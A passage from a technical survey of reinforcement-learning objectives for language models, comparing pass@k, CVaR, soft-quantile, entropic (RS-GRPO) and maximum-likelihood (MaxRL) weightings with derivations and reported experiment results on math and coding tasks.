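The counting argument works for any score that depends on k rewards regardless of their order, not just the maximum. One such score is the average of the lowest αk rewards, which is the minimum of four rewards when k = 4 and α = 1/4. In the group of eight, the centered weights for this score are −1.60, −0.46, 0.11 and 0.34 for the four worst answers and 0.40 for each of the four best. The expected update is exactly the gradient of the expected minimum of four.

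The expected minimum of four is milder than CVaR at α = 1/4. For rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the CVaR is 0.125 and the expected minimum is 0.20. Averaging the lowest two of eight gives 0.167. The gap closes only as k grows, and k must stay below the group size. With right-or-wrong rewards, the expected minimum has the advantage of no completely flat region, because it equals p⁴, the chance that all four answers are correct. Its slope is still tiny on hard prompts, at 0.004 when p = 0.1.

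A developer who wants to optimize CVaR itself can center the capped rewards min(R, q) from the earlier derivation. With q = 2, the capped rewards in the group of eight are one 1 and seven 2s. Subtracting the average of the other seven from each capped reward gives −1 for the worst answer and 1/7 for each of the rest, so the seven discarded answers again share one weight. This centering keeps the expected gradient correct only if q comes from outside the group. If q is computed from the group, each rollout influences its own baseline, the same problem as with max@k.

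Centering is valid for CVaR but helps little, because a constant baseline removes at most a fraction α of the average squared weight. For pass@k, that maximum is the success rate, which can be much higher than α.

### Other routes to the same weights

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, developed centered weights by refining a crude method. They first split the rollouts into separate sets of k, gave every rollout the highest reward in its set, and standardized these rewards as GRPO does. They then drew random overlapping sets from the same rollouts. With 32 rollouts, this did about as well on pass@k as separate sets from 128 rollouts, but performance dropped sharply around step 400. Finally, they replaced the random draws with an exact average over all sets, which made training steadier.

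Before standardization, their weights are uᵢ − vᵢ times the constant (N − k)/N. They then divide by the standard deviation of the set maxima, which varies from group to group. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* shows that in large groups this division changes the objective from pass@k to

(2/k) arcsin √(pass@k).

Both objectives are highest when the model always succeeds, but the second keeps more weight on prompts with a high pass@k. It weights a prompt with a pass@k of 99%, relative to one at 50%, about five times as heavily as exact pass@k training does.

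*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop ordinary training from making best-of-N sampling worse at large N. The method replaces each reward with (k/N) uᵢ, which again becomes a constant times uᵢ − vᵢ after subtracting the group mean. The paper also extends the method to rollouts from an older version of the model. According to Takashiro and colleagues, this extension uses approximate probability ratios, so the equivalence no longer holds there.

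Standardizing the transformed rewards can cancel the effect of the transformation. With right-or-wrong rewards, uᵢ takes at most two values in a group, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. Scaling two values to mean zero and standard deviation one gives exactly GRPO's weights, whatever k is. Unmodified GRPO software given such rewards would therefore train for average reward, except in groups where all uᵢ are equal. Graded rewards avoid this cancellation, and Bagirov and colleagues describe continuous rewards as crucial to their method. Chen, Qin and colleagues avoid it by dividing by the standard deviation of the set maxima instead of that of the rollout weights.

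*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* also derives an estimator called RLOO_K, which multiplies each RLOO weight by the estimated chance that k − 1 of the other rollouts all fail. This factor differs between correct and wrong answers, so the expected gradient is exact but the weights do not add up to zero. The table compares the methods for a group of four rollouts with k = 2.

| Method | One correct: correct / wrong | Two correct: correct / wrong | Centered | Exact pass@k gradient |
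|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKPO | 1 / 0 | 0.67 / 0 | No | Yes |
| RLOO_K | 1 / −0.22 | 0.44 / −0.22 | No | Yes |
| MaxPO | 1 / −0.33 | 0.33 / −0.33 | Yes | Yes |
| Pass@k Training | 1 / −0.33 | 0.45 / −0.45 | Yes | No |
| Standardized uᵢ (same as GRPO) | 1.73 / −0.58 | 1 / −1 | Yes | No |

Chen, Qin and colleagues also blend pass@k weights with ordinary GRPO weights according to the group's success rate, to keep some signal on easier prompts. Unless k is small compared with N, the blend is nearly the same as multiplying GRPO's weights by the failure rate, so the choice of k hardly matters.

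### Experiments with PKPO

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 16 rollouts per prompt. They compared several values of k with ordinary training (k = 1), Tang and colleagues' method at k = 16, and a bonus for policy entropy. The tasks included the MATH competition problems and the easy public part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Each cell shows pass@1 and pass@16 on held-out problems, in percent.

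| Training | MATH, Gemma 2 9B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | ARC, Gemma 2 9B | ARC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, k = 1 | 22.2 / 42.6 | 51.2 / 56.8 | 2.0 / 8.2 | 3.3 / 8.0 |
| PKPO, k = 8 | 20.7 / 48.4 | 48.6 / 61.9 | 26.7 / 44.5 | 29.7 / 43.1 |
| Tang and colleagues, k = 16 | 19.5 / 44.8 | 48.2 / 58.6 | 6.0 / 10.2 | 8.0 / 18.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 20.9 / 44.0 | 48.5 / 58.2 | 4.0 / 8.9 | 8.0 / 14.7 |

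On MATH, PKPO raised pass@16 by five to six points and lowered pass@1 slightly, with standard errors below one point over three runs. The comparison with the k = 16 method is the best evidence here that gradient noise matters. That method trains for exactly what pass@16 measures, yet it scored lower than PKPO trained for the best of eight. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to its higher variance, since with k = N there is only one set of k samples to average over.

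The gains were larger on ARC, where ordinary training of the Gemma model found a correct answer at least once for 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% for PKPO. PKPO also improved pass@1. The paper attributes these results to better exploration, but optimizing pass@8 also moves most of the gradient to prompts with low success rates, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

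The programming experiment used a graded reward, the share of unit tests that a program passes. Gemma 9B was trained on one set of short programming problems and tested on a different set. Its pass@8 on the second set was 65.6% after training with k = 8 and 55.1% after ordinary training.

### Lowering k during training

Because PKPO works for any k up to the group size, a developer can change k during a run. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model had a higher pass@k for every k above 1 than a model given ordinary training throughout, and its pass@1 was no lower. This schedule is meant to help the model find many ways of solving problems first and then make it reliable.

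Chen, Qin and colleagues tried the same order, pass@k training followed by ordinary training, on a collection of logic and number puzzles. The 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 was 12.9% after ordinary training alone, 17.9% after pass@k training alone, and 30.8% after both. Much of the last gain came from the cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. A 32-billion-parameter model already solved 95.8% of the cryptography puzzles after ordinary training, and the two-phase schedule raised its overall pass@1 only from 45.2% to 46.8%. The benefit may therefore depend on whether ordinary training gets stuck on something the model could learn.

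A larger k also shrinks the weights and slows training. On maze tasks with 32 rollouts, Chen, Qin and colleagues found that runs with k = 4, 8 and 16 all reached high rewards, but the larger values took longer. Raising the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ made training with k = 8 faster than with k = 4 at the original rate. Comparisons between values of k at a fixed learning rate therefore partly reflect differences in step size.

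### Experiments with MaxPO

Takashiro and colleagues compared MaxPO with PKPO on two language models, with eight rollouts per prompt and k = 2. The two methods differ only in the baseline, so the comparison isolates the effect of centering. They measured pass@k on five sets of math problems, using 1,024 samples per problem. The table gives the average over the five sets, in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@256 | Llama-3.2-3B, pass@1 | Llama-3.2-3B, pass@256 |
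|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.7 | 69.3 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| PKPO | 37.2 | 70.6 | 20.1 | 63.5 |
| MaxPO | 39.9 | 74.3 | 21.8 | 65.0 |

MaxPO's pass@256 was 3.7 percentage points higher than PKPO's for Qwen (a 5.2% relative gain) and 1.5 points higher for Llama (2.4%). Qwen improved on all five problem sets and Llama on four. Centering also recovered most of the pass@1 that PKPO lost compared with GRPO, which suggests that part of that drop came from noise rather than the objective.

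To check that centering reduces noise, Takashiro and colleagues estimated gradient variance during training from running averages that the Adam optimizer already stores. Measuring the variance directly would require many gradient estimates for the same model. For each parameter, Adam tracks an average m of the gradient and an average v of its square. Since variance is the average square minus the square of the average, they summed v − m² over all parameters. For Llama, this proxy was 77.4% lower with MaxPO than with PKPO at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

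The proxy is only a rough measure because the running averages cover many steps and so also reflect changes in the true gradient as the model learns. It also falls when gradients shrink, for example because the model solves more of its training prompts. The choice of problems probably helped too, since centering removes the most noise at high success rates, and the Llama model trained on grade-school math and the easiest level of MATH, where success rates are likely to be high.

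The result at k = 2 is also limited evidence about stronger tail objectives. In simulations with groups of eight and k between 2 and 6, the leave-two-out baseline reduced variance most at moderate k. At larger k, the six comparison rollouts form few distinct subsets of size k − 1, so the baseline itself becomes noisy. In the language-model runs, raising k from 2 to 4 improved pass@256 further but lowered pass@1.

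## Soft quantiles and exponential weights

A baseline brings discarded rollouts back into the update but gives most of them the same weight. The underlying problem is the hard cutoff at the quantile, which separates rollouts with nearly identical rewards. Soft objectives replace this cutoff with weights that change gradually. More rollouts then contribute to the update, which lowers its variance, but the update no longer follows the original objective exactly.

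### Averaging nearby quantiles

A quantile can jump when the policy barely changes. If answers earn 0 or 1 and 49% of them fail, the median reward is 1. If 51% fail, it is 0. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, remove the jump by averaging the quantiles just below the target level τ:

smoothed quantile = (1/b) ∫ q(u) du, for u from τ − b to τ.

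The bandwidth b controls the smoothing. With τ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the smoothed median falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the failure rate rises from 40% to 50%. In the invented group of eight with rewards 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12, the median is 4. The smoothed median is 3.5 at b = 1/4 and 2.5 at b = 1/2. The last value is the lower-tail CVaR at α = 1/2, because setting b = τ averages every quantile below the target. CVaR is therefore a smoothed quantile with the widest possible bandwidth.

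A wider bandwidth b makes the objective less sensitive to estimation errors but moves it further from the exact quantile. The paper's bound on the total loss over T training episodes has a term for each effect. The estimation term grows as √T/b, and the other term is the gap between the smoothed and exact quantiles. When rewards take finitely many values, the quantile is constant over a range of levels just below τ. The gap is zero when b is at most ρ, the width of the narrowest such range across all policies.

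Nobody knows ρ in advance, so the algorithm lowers b slowly, using b = τ / log(e + t) at episode t. For τ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, b falls below ρ after about 22,000 episodes. Smoothing cannot fully remove the difficulty, because when training runs long enough, every algorithm has a worst-case loss of at least order H√(AT)/ρ, where H is the number of steps per episode and A is the number of actions.

In a test, a seller saw up to ten random offers from 0 to 24 and had to decide when to accept. With τ = 0.1, the learned policy accepted a first offer of 14 or more, while with τ = 0.9 it accepted only 24, so the smoothed objective still distinguished cautious from ambitious targets. But the algorithm learns a model of a small environment and plans with it, so its guarantees do not apply to policy gradients for language models.

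### Softening the cut itself

A policy gradient needs a soft version of the test "is R at or below q?" Statisticians use such a test in quantile regression, which fits a quantile of the data instead of the mean. *High-Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2021) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a range set by a bandwidth h. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) reports that the resulting bias is of order h², so halving a small bandwidth cuts the bias to about a quarter.

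The same idea gives a soft version of lower-tail CVaR. With the logistic curve, a rollout's degree of membership in the tail is

1 / (1 + e^(−(q − R)/h)),

and q is the value at which the memberships add up to αN. The distance below the quantile, max(q − R, 0), becomes h log(1 + e^((q − R)/h)). The table applies this to the group of eight with α = 1/4 and h = 1, which gives q = 2.37. It leaves out the common factor 1/(αN) in the weights.

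| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard membership | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft membership | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Hard weight | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft weight | −1.59 | −0.89 | −0.43 | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The hard estimator learns only from the worst answer, while the soft one also learns from the next few and ranks them correctly.

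Softening the cut helps less on a tail barrier, where the worst answers all earn the same reward. For right-or-wrong rewards with α = 0.1, hard CVaR multiplies the gradient of the success rate by 10 when that rate is 95% and by 0 when it is 50%. With a bandwidth of h = 0.1, the soft version multiplies it by 7.1 at 95% and by 0.22 at 50%. The multiplier at 50% is roughly proportional to h, so a bandwidth narrow enough to preserve the tail objective leaves almost no gradient on the barrier.

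### Learning the threshold alongside the policy

Another way to avoid a noisy cut is to stop computing the quantile from the current group. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula from earlier makes this possible because its threshold is a variable, written here as c:

CVaR = max over c of { c − (1/α) E[max(c − R, 0)] }.

The slope with respect to c is 1 − P(R < c)/α, which is zero when a fraction α of the rewards lies below c. Training can therefore adjust the policy and the threshold together. Each rollout gets the weight

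−max(c − R, 0)/α,

and after each group the threshold moves by

c ← c + step × (α − share of rollouts below c).

The rollout weight is the capped reward min(R, c)/α plus a constant. Return capping is therefore the Rockafellar–Uryasev objective with a particular rule for setting c.

Because c comes from earlier groups, it does not depend on the rollouts it helps to weight. This removes one source of bias but makes the dependence on α less favorable. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) compare methods for minimizing the average of the worst losses in supervised learning. To reach accuracy ε, the known bound for learning the threshold jointly is of order 1/(α²ε²) gradient evaluations. Their best method needs order 1/(αε²), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. At α = 0.05, the two differ by a factor of 20. A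 badly placed threshold helps explain the gap, because if every sample falls on the wrong side of it, they all enter the gradient with the large multiplier 1/α.

Levy and colleagues also studied the simpler method of finding the tail within each batch. For a batch of n samples, the bias in the CVaR value is at most of order 1/√(αn), and the variance of the gradient falls as 1/n. When they trained linear image classifiers, the bias was negligible even with batches of 10. An unbiased estimator had higher variance and did worse in practice than the batch estimator with a well-tuned batch size. This supports accepting some bias to reduce variance, but supervised learning is an easier case because the gradient of each loss is directly available, so an error in the threshold only changes which samples count. In a policy gradient, the error also changes the number that multiplies each score function.

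Learning the threshold does not remove a tail barrier either. With right-or-wrong rewards and a threshold c between 0 and 1, the objective equals c × (1 − (1 − p)/α), where p is the success rate. If more than a fraction α of the answers fail, the best threshold is zero, which gives every rollout zero weight, so the prompt provides a signal only while c is still falling toward zero.

Quantile tracking uses a similar update when the objective is the quantile itself. *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) penalizes outcomes at or below a running estimate of the quantile and adjusts the estimate after every episode. With α = 0.05 and a step size of 0.1, an outcome at or below the estimate lowers it by 0.095, and any other outcome raises it by 0.005. These changes balance when one outcome in 20 falls at or below the estimate. *Quantile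 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) updates the threshold more slowly than the learned action values so that the values can adjust to it.

Slow tracking averages out the noise of single batches but lags behind an improving policy. In the example above, the estimate rises by 0.5 only after 100 consecutive outcomes above it. If each prompt has its own threshold, collecting those outcomes takes more than six groups of 16 rollouts for the same prompt.

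### The entropic objective

The entropic objective has no threshold at all. It averages an exponential function of the reward and converts the result back to the reward scale:

J = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)].

The parameter β sets how strongly the objective favors high rewards. Differentiating the logarithm and using the identity behind REINFORCE gives

∇J = (1/β) E[exp(βR) ∇ log π(y | x)] / E[exp(βR)].

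Subtracting the constant 1/β as a baseline leaves the weight

w = (1/β) (exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)] − 1).

In practice, the group's average of exp(βR) replaces the expectation, which centers the weights. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds RS-GRPO (risk-sensitive GRPO) on this weight.

For small β, expanding the logarithm gives

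J ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var(R),

so the objective is the average reward plus a small bonus for variance, and at β → 0 it is the average alone. For large β, suppose that the highest possible reward M has probability m. Then J lies between M − log(1/m)/β and M, so it approaches the highest reward as β grows. A negative β reverses the preference, and J approaches the lowest reward as β falls toward −∞.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the objective multiplies the gradient of the success rate p by

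(e^β − 1) / (β (1 + p(e^β − 1))).

The table compares this prompt weight with that of pass@8. Average-reward training has a weight of 1 in every row.

| Success rate p | Entropic, β = 2 | Entropic, β = 4 | Entropic, β = 8 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.0000008 |

The entropic objective gives hard prompts more weight but, unlike pass@8, keeps a useful weight on easy ones. For large β, the weight is close to 1/(βp), the same form that log-likelihood objectives produce.

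Changing the sign of β reverses the order of the weights in the table. At β = −4, a prompt with a 90% success rate has a weight of 2.1, and one with a 10% success rate has a weight of 0.27. A developer can therefore emphasize reliability without the flat region of lower-tail CVaR.

### How concentrated the weights are

Suppose that one of 16 rollouts succeeds. Before the baseline, the success has weight e^β and each failure has weight 1, so the effective sample size is

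(e^β + 15)² / (e^(2β) + 15).

| β | Effective sample size | Success's share of the raw weight | Centered weight, success | Centered weight, each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 6% | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 15% | 1.45 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 33% | 2.14 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 78% | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 99.5% | 1.87 | −0.12 |

The softness of the weights therefore depends on β. At β = 1 the raw weights use nearly the whole group, while at β = 8 they produce a hard tail containing only the best rollout.

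After centering, however, the success's weight is 15 times a failure's in every row, as in GRPO. With right-or-wrong rewards, β therefore changes the size of a group's update but not its direction. The extra noise at large β comes from relying more on prompts with few successes.

With graded rewards, β also changes how answers compare within a group. In the invented group of eight, the effective sample size is 7.0 at β = 0.1 and 1.4 at β = 0.5. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, so if all rewards were ten times larger, β would have to be ten times smaller to produce the same raw weights.

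Small groups also limit how large β can usefully be, because dividing by the group's own average biases the update. At a success rate of 1%, most groups of 16 contain no success, and a lone success can receive at most the group's total weight. As a result, the expected update has about 69% of the correct length at β = 2 but only 14% at β = 8.

### Between CVaR and exponential weights

Levy and colleagues define a smoothed CVaR that connects the two kinds of objective. CVaR gives every sample in the tail the multiplier 1/α and every other sample zero. The smoothed version adds a penalty, with strength λ, on how far the multipliers depart from equal weighting. The best multiplier for a sample is then

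min(1/α, e^((loss − η)/λ)),

where η makes the multipliers average 1. As λ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary CVaR. Without the cap at 1/α, it becomes exponential weighting with β = 1/λ.

The cap keeps the bias small by limiting the penalty to λ log(1/α). At α = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the smoothed value differs from CVaR by at most 0.03. The cap also prevents one outlier from receiving nearly all the weight. For the upper tail of the group of eight, with α = 1/4 and λ = 1, the rewards 12, 7, 6 and 5 receive 50%, 32%, 12% and 4% of the weight. Hard CVaR splits the weight evenly between 12 and 7, while uncapped exponential weights with β = 1 would give 12 more than 98%.

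These formulas describe how much each reward counts toward the objective, which is not always the weight that should multiply its score function. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for this weight. It is the rate at which the objective changes when the policy makes a rollout's answer slightly more likely, estimated from the group. For CVaR, the weight is the capped reward min(R, q)/α, and for the entropic objective it is exp(βR) / (β E[exp(βR)]).

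The rule can give surprising results. Soft best-of-N generates candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(βR). A developer might want to maximize the expected reward of the chosen answer, m. The weight is then

(exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)]) × (R − m).

In the group of eight at β = 0.32, the second-best answer, with reward 7, gets a weight of −2.2, and the worst answer gets −1.2. The second-best answer gets the larger penalty because the selection step picks it more often in place of the answer with reward 12. The entropic objective uses the same exponentials but always gives the better answer the higher weight.

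### RS-GRPO on math problems

Jiang and colleagues argue that pretrained models start with most of their probability on a few kinds of answer, and that ordinary training can get stuck there. In their example with 100 possible actions, the best action earns 1.0, but the policy starts concentrated around a weaker peak that earns 0.6. Training stayed at 0.6 with β below 4 and reached 1.0 with β of 4 or more.

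Their analysis explains why. When a mediocre action is better than average, ordinary training can raise its probability so much that the best action becomes less likely. A large enough β prevents this, because only the best action then has a positive weight. Raising β beyond some point makes each step's improvement smaller, partly because of the factor 1/β.

The argument requires rewards between the best and the worst. The math experiments used only rewards of 0 and 1, so there were no mediocre answers that could be favored over correct ones in this way. The gains there more likely come from the greater weight on hard prompts.

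Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 16 rollouts per prompt. They discarded groups whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed, and used no entropy bonus. They tested on MATH500 and five competition sets of 30 or 40 problems each: AIME 2024 and 2025, HMMT February 2024 and 2025, and CMIMC 2025. For comparison, they ran the Pass@k Training method of Chen, Qin and colleagues and a method by Mahdavi and colleagues, which multiplies ordinary centered weights by the pass@k prompt weight. RS-GRPO used β = 2 and the pass@k methods used k = 4. The table shows pass@1 and pass@32 in percent, averaged over the six tests.

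| Model and training problems | Before training | GRPO | Pass@k Training | Mahdavi and colleagues | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 20.9 / 41.2 | 20.4 / 42.3 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 26.3 / 49.8 | 26.2 / 51.0 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 24.4 / 45.8 | 22.9 / 44.8 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
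| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | not tested | not tested | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | not tested | not tested | 30.3 / 53.1 |

RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 1.6 to 5 points over GRPO in these runs, and it raised pass@1 in all but the first. The other pass@k methods did about as well as RS-GRPO or better on pass@32, but worse on pass@1. This fits the difference in prompt weights, since the other methods give easy prompts very little or no weight. For example, with groups of 16 and k = 4, the weights in Pass@k Training before any rescaling are zero when more than 12 rollouts succeed.

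PKPO, the uncentered method of Walder and Karkhanis, scored below GRPO on both measures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, at 16.7% and 36.6%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its lack of negative weights. The result supports centering, though Walder and Karkhanis found gains in pass@k with other models and larger k.

Jiang and colleagues compared β values of 0, 2, 4 and 8 on the two Qwen2.5-Math models. With larger values, the models solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward rose more slowly. Jiang and colleagues recommend β = 2 because it improved pass@32 without lowering pass@1, and on the 7-billion-parameter model it raised pass@1 by one to two points.

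A separate test of pass@k up to k = 1,024 used β = 8. At k above 256, GRPO scored below the untrained model for several models, including both Qwen2.5-Math models and Qwen3-4B. RS-GRPO stayed above the untrained model for these three. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, RS-GRPO beat GRPO but not the untrained model at high k. Llama's pass@32 on MATH500 also fell at β = 2, from 89.6% before training to 78.4% with GRPO and 83.8% with RS-GRPO.

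In a problem-by-problem comparison using the 7-billion-parameter model, 8% of the problems that GRPO never solved had a success rate of up to 40% under RS-GRPO, and 3% moved the other way. On the easiest problems, RS-GRPO was more likely than GRPO to make occasional errors. The evidence is fairly consistent across models, but five of the tests are small, and all the evidence comes from math with right-or-wrong rewards.

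### Setting β from the rewards

A fixed β is harder to choose when rewards are graded and their spread changes during training. If all rewards in a group lie between 0.98 and 1, then at β = 2 the largest raw weight is at most about 4% above the smallest. Early in training, when rewards vary widely, the same β can let one rollout dominate.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, adjust β for every group. Their system, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on a single scientific or engineering problem to find one excellent solution. Let vᵢ be a rollout's share of the total exponential weight. The system chooses β so that

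Σ vᵢ log(N vᵢ) = log 2.

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the shares are from equal. It is zero at β = 0 and rises with β, so a simple search finds the solution. A hard cut that keeps the best half of the group with equal weights has the same divergence, log 2.

For the group of eight, the rule gives β ≈ 0.32. The best answer then has 60% of the weight, and the effective sample size is 2.6. If every reward were a tenth as large, β would be 3.2 and the weights would not change. TTT-Discover also leaves out the factor 1/β, so a large β does not shrink the update.

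When TTT-Discover converts the shares into weights, it compares each rollout's exponential with the average exponential of the others. In the group of eight, this raises the best answer's weight from 3.8 to 9.4, and the weights no longer sum to zero. The system uses groups of 64, where leaving out one rollout usually matters less.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the rule on a competition task to write fast GPU code. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps of 512 rollouts. The best program ran in 1,203 microseconds with adaptive β, 1,484 with β fixed at 2, and 1,986 with average-reward training. The best human entry took 1,371. All three runs reused earlier solutions in the same way. Without reuse, adaptive β reached only 5,274 microseconds, so reuse contributed more than the choice of objective.

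The comparison covers one task, with one reported result per setting. The fixed β came from Jiang and colleagues' work with rewards of 0 and 1, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that a β tuned for the task might have done better.

The rule does not suit right-or-wrong rewards. If half or more of a group succeeds, no finite β reaches a divergence of log 2, because even putting all the weight on the successes spreads it over at least half the group. Yuksekgonul and colleagues restrict their method to continuous rewards. On math problems, Jiang and colleagues tried lowering β during training, switching to average reward after an initial phase, and using larger β for harder prompts. The first of these resembles annealing k, or running the soft-risk schedule in reverse. None gave a better pass@1 than a fixed β of 2. Adapting β may matter less on these problems because the gap between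 a right and a wrong answer is always 1.

Adapting β also does not guarantee that the model keeps trying different approaches. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) ran TTT-Discover with the smaller model Qwen3-8B on four mathematical problems. They grouped correct solutions by type of algorithm and measured the entropy of the resulting distribution, which fell to 0.65 bits by the fifth pass. Their version trains five variants of the model and adds a bonus for answers on which the variants disagree. The bonus grows with β, since a large β indicates that the rewards in a group have become similar. This kept the entropy at about 1.42 bits, and the best solution found was better on three of the four problems.

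## Weighting outcomes by how rare they are

Exponential weights avoid a hard cutoff but require choosing β, just as CVaR requires choosing a tail level α and max@k requires choosing a number of attempts. Two methods from 2026 need none of these settings. They weight each outcome by the inverse of its probability, so a result the model reaches once in a hundred attempts counts ten times as much as one it reaches once in ten.

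### The logarithm of the success probability

MaxRL, short for maximum likelihood reinforcement learning, is a method for right-or-wrong rewards. Average-reward training maximizes the success rate p on each prompt, while MaxRL maximizes log p. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, took the objective from supervised learning, where classifiers usually maximize the log-probability of the correct label. The chain rule gives the gradient:

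∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p.

The prompt weight is 100 at a success rate of 1%, 10 at 10%, and 1.1 at 90%. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another's from 40% to 80%.

The same gradient is also a mixture of pass@k gradients for every k. The logarithm has the power series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

and (1 − p)^k equals 1 − pass@k. Differentiating each term gives

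∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + (1/2) ∇ pass@2 + (1/3) ∇ pass@3 + …

Average-reward training keeps only the first term of the sum, and training for pass@8 keeps only the eighth. The full sum gives every prompt a weight of at least 1.

The estimator is simple. Dividing the REINFORCE gradient by p turns an average over all answers into an average over correct ones:

∇ log p = E[∇ log π(y | x) | y is correct].

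MaxRL therefore adds up the score functions of the c correct rollouts in a group and divides by c, where REINFORCE divides by N. To reduce noise, it also subtracts the average score function of the whole group. The multipliers are then

correct: 1/c − 1/N,

wrong: −1/N,

and a group without a correct answer produces no update. These are the centered rewards divided by N times the group's mean reward, so MaxRL amounts to GRPO with the mean in place of the standard deviation.

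MaxRL gives correct and wrong answers within a group the same relative weights as GRPO does, but it weights the groups differently. In groups of 16, a lone success gets 15 times the weight of a success in a half-correct group, compared with about 3.9 times in GRPO. GRPO gives more weight to easy prompts. Its prompt weight rises to 4.6 at a success rate of 95%, while MaxRL's is 1.05. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this extra weight contributes to GRPO's loss of pass@k, but they did not test this.

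### Group size as part of the objective

A finite group cannot deliver the full 1/p weight, because all N rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^N and the update is then zero. The expected update of the version without a baseline is

((1 − (1 − p)^N) / p) ∇p,

which equals the first N terms of the pass@k series. In average-reward training, a larger group only reduces the noise around a fixed target. In MaxRL, it also changes the target. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, the weight is 1 with a single rollout, about 15 with 16 rollouts and about 72 with 128, on the way to a limit of 100.

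The centered version skips the baseline when every rollout fails. This drops one more term, so N rollouts give the first N − 1 terms. With two rollouts per prompt, only the first term remains, and MaxRL is exactly average-reward training.

Group size affects both the noise and the objective, so a developer who halves the group to save compute also moves the objective toward the average, and a comparison between group sizes mixes the two effects. To reduce noise without changing the objective, the developer could split 64 rollouts into four groups of 16, compute the weights within each group, and average the updates.

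*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a more reassuring account of small groups. The model still learns to imitate its own correct answers to each prompt, and the small group only multiplies the prompt's influence by 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the success rate and N is the number of rollouts. At a 1% success rate and 16 rollouts, that factor is 0.15, so the hardest prompts lose most of the extra weight that the logarithm was meant to give them.

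### Does the 1/p weight add noise?

One objection to a 1/p weight is that it amplifies the gradient where successes are rarest and estimates are worst. Suppose a batch contains two prompts, one with a success rate of 50% and one with 1%, with 16 samples per prompt, score functions of equal length and no baseline. Under plain REINFORCE, the hard prompt contributes about 2% of the gradient variance. Under MaxRL it contributes about half, even though its group contains no success in 85% of steps. The hard prompt's own noise-to-signal ratio is nearly the same under both methods, but the whole update depends much more on that prompt under MaxRL.

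Tajwar and colleagues measured gradient variance relative to the squared length of the expected gradient in image classification, mazes and grade-school math. This ratio fell as groups grew for MaxRL, GRPO and RLOO. A larger group also shifts MaxRL toward the prompts with the noisiest estimates, so the drop was not guaranteed. Subtracting the group's average score function reduced the variance further, mostly in small groups. Extra rollouts therefore still help, but in a group of 8 or 16 a hard prompt's contribution depends largely on chance.

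Over a whole run, the larger weight on rare successes can also create more training signal. If a prompt's success rate rises from 1% to 5%, the share of 16-sample groups with at least one success rises from 15% to 56%. In most of Tajwar and colleagues' training runs, MaxRL found at least one correct answer for a larger share of the training prompts than GRPO did.

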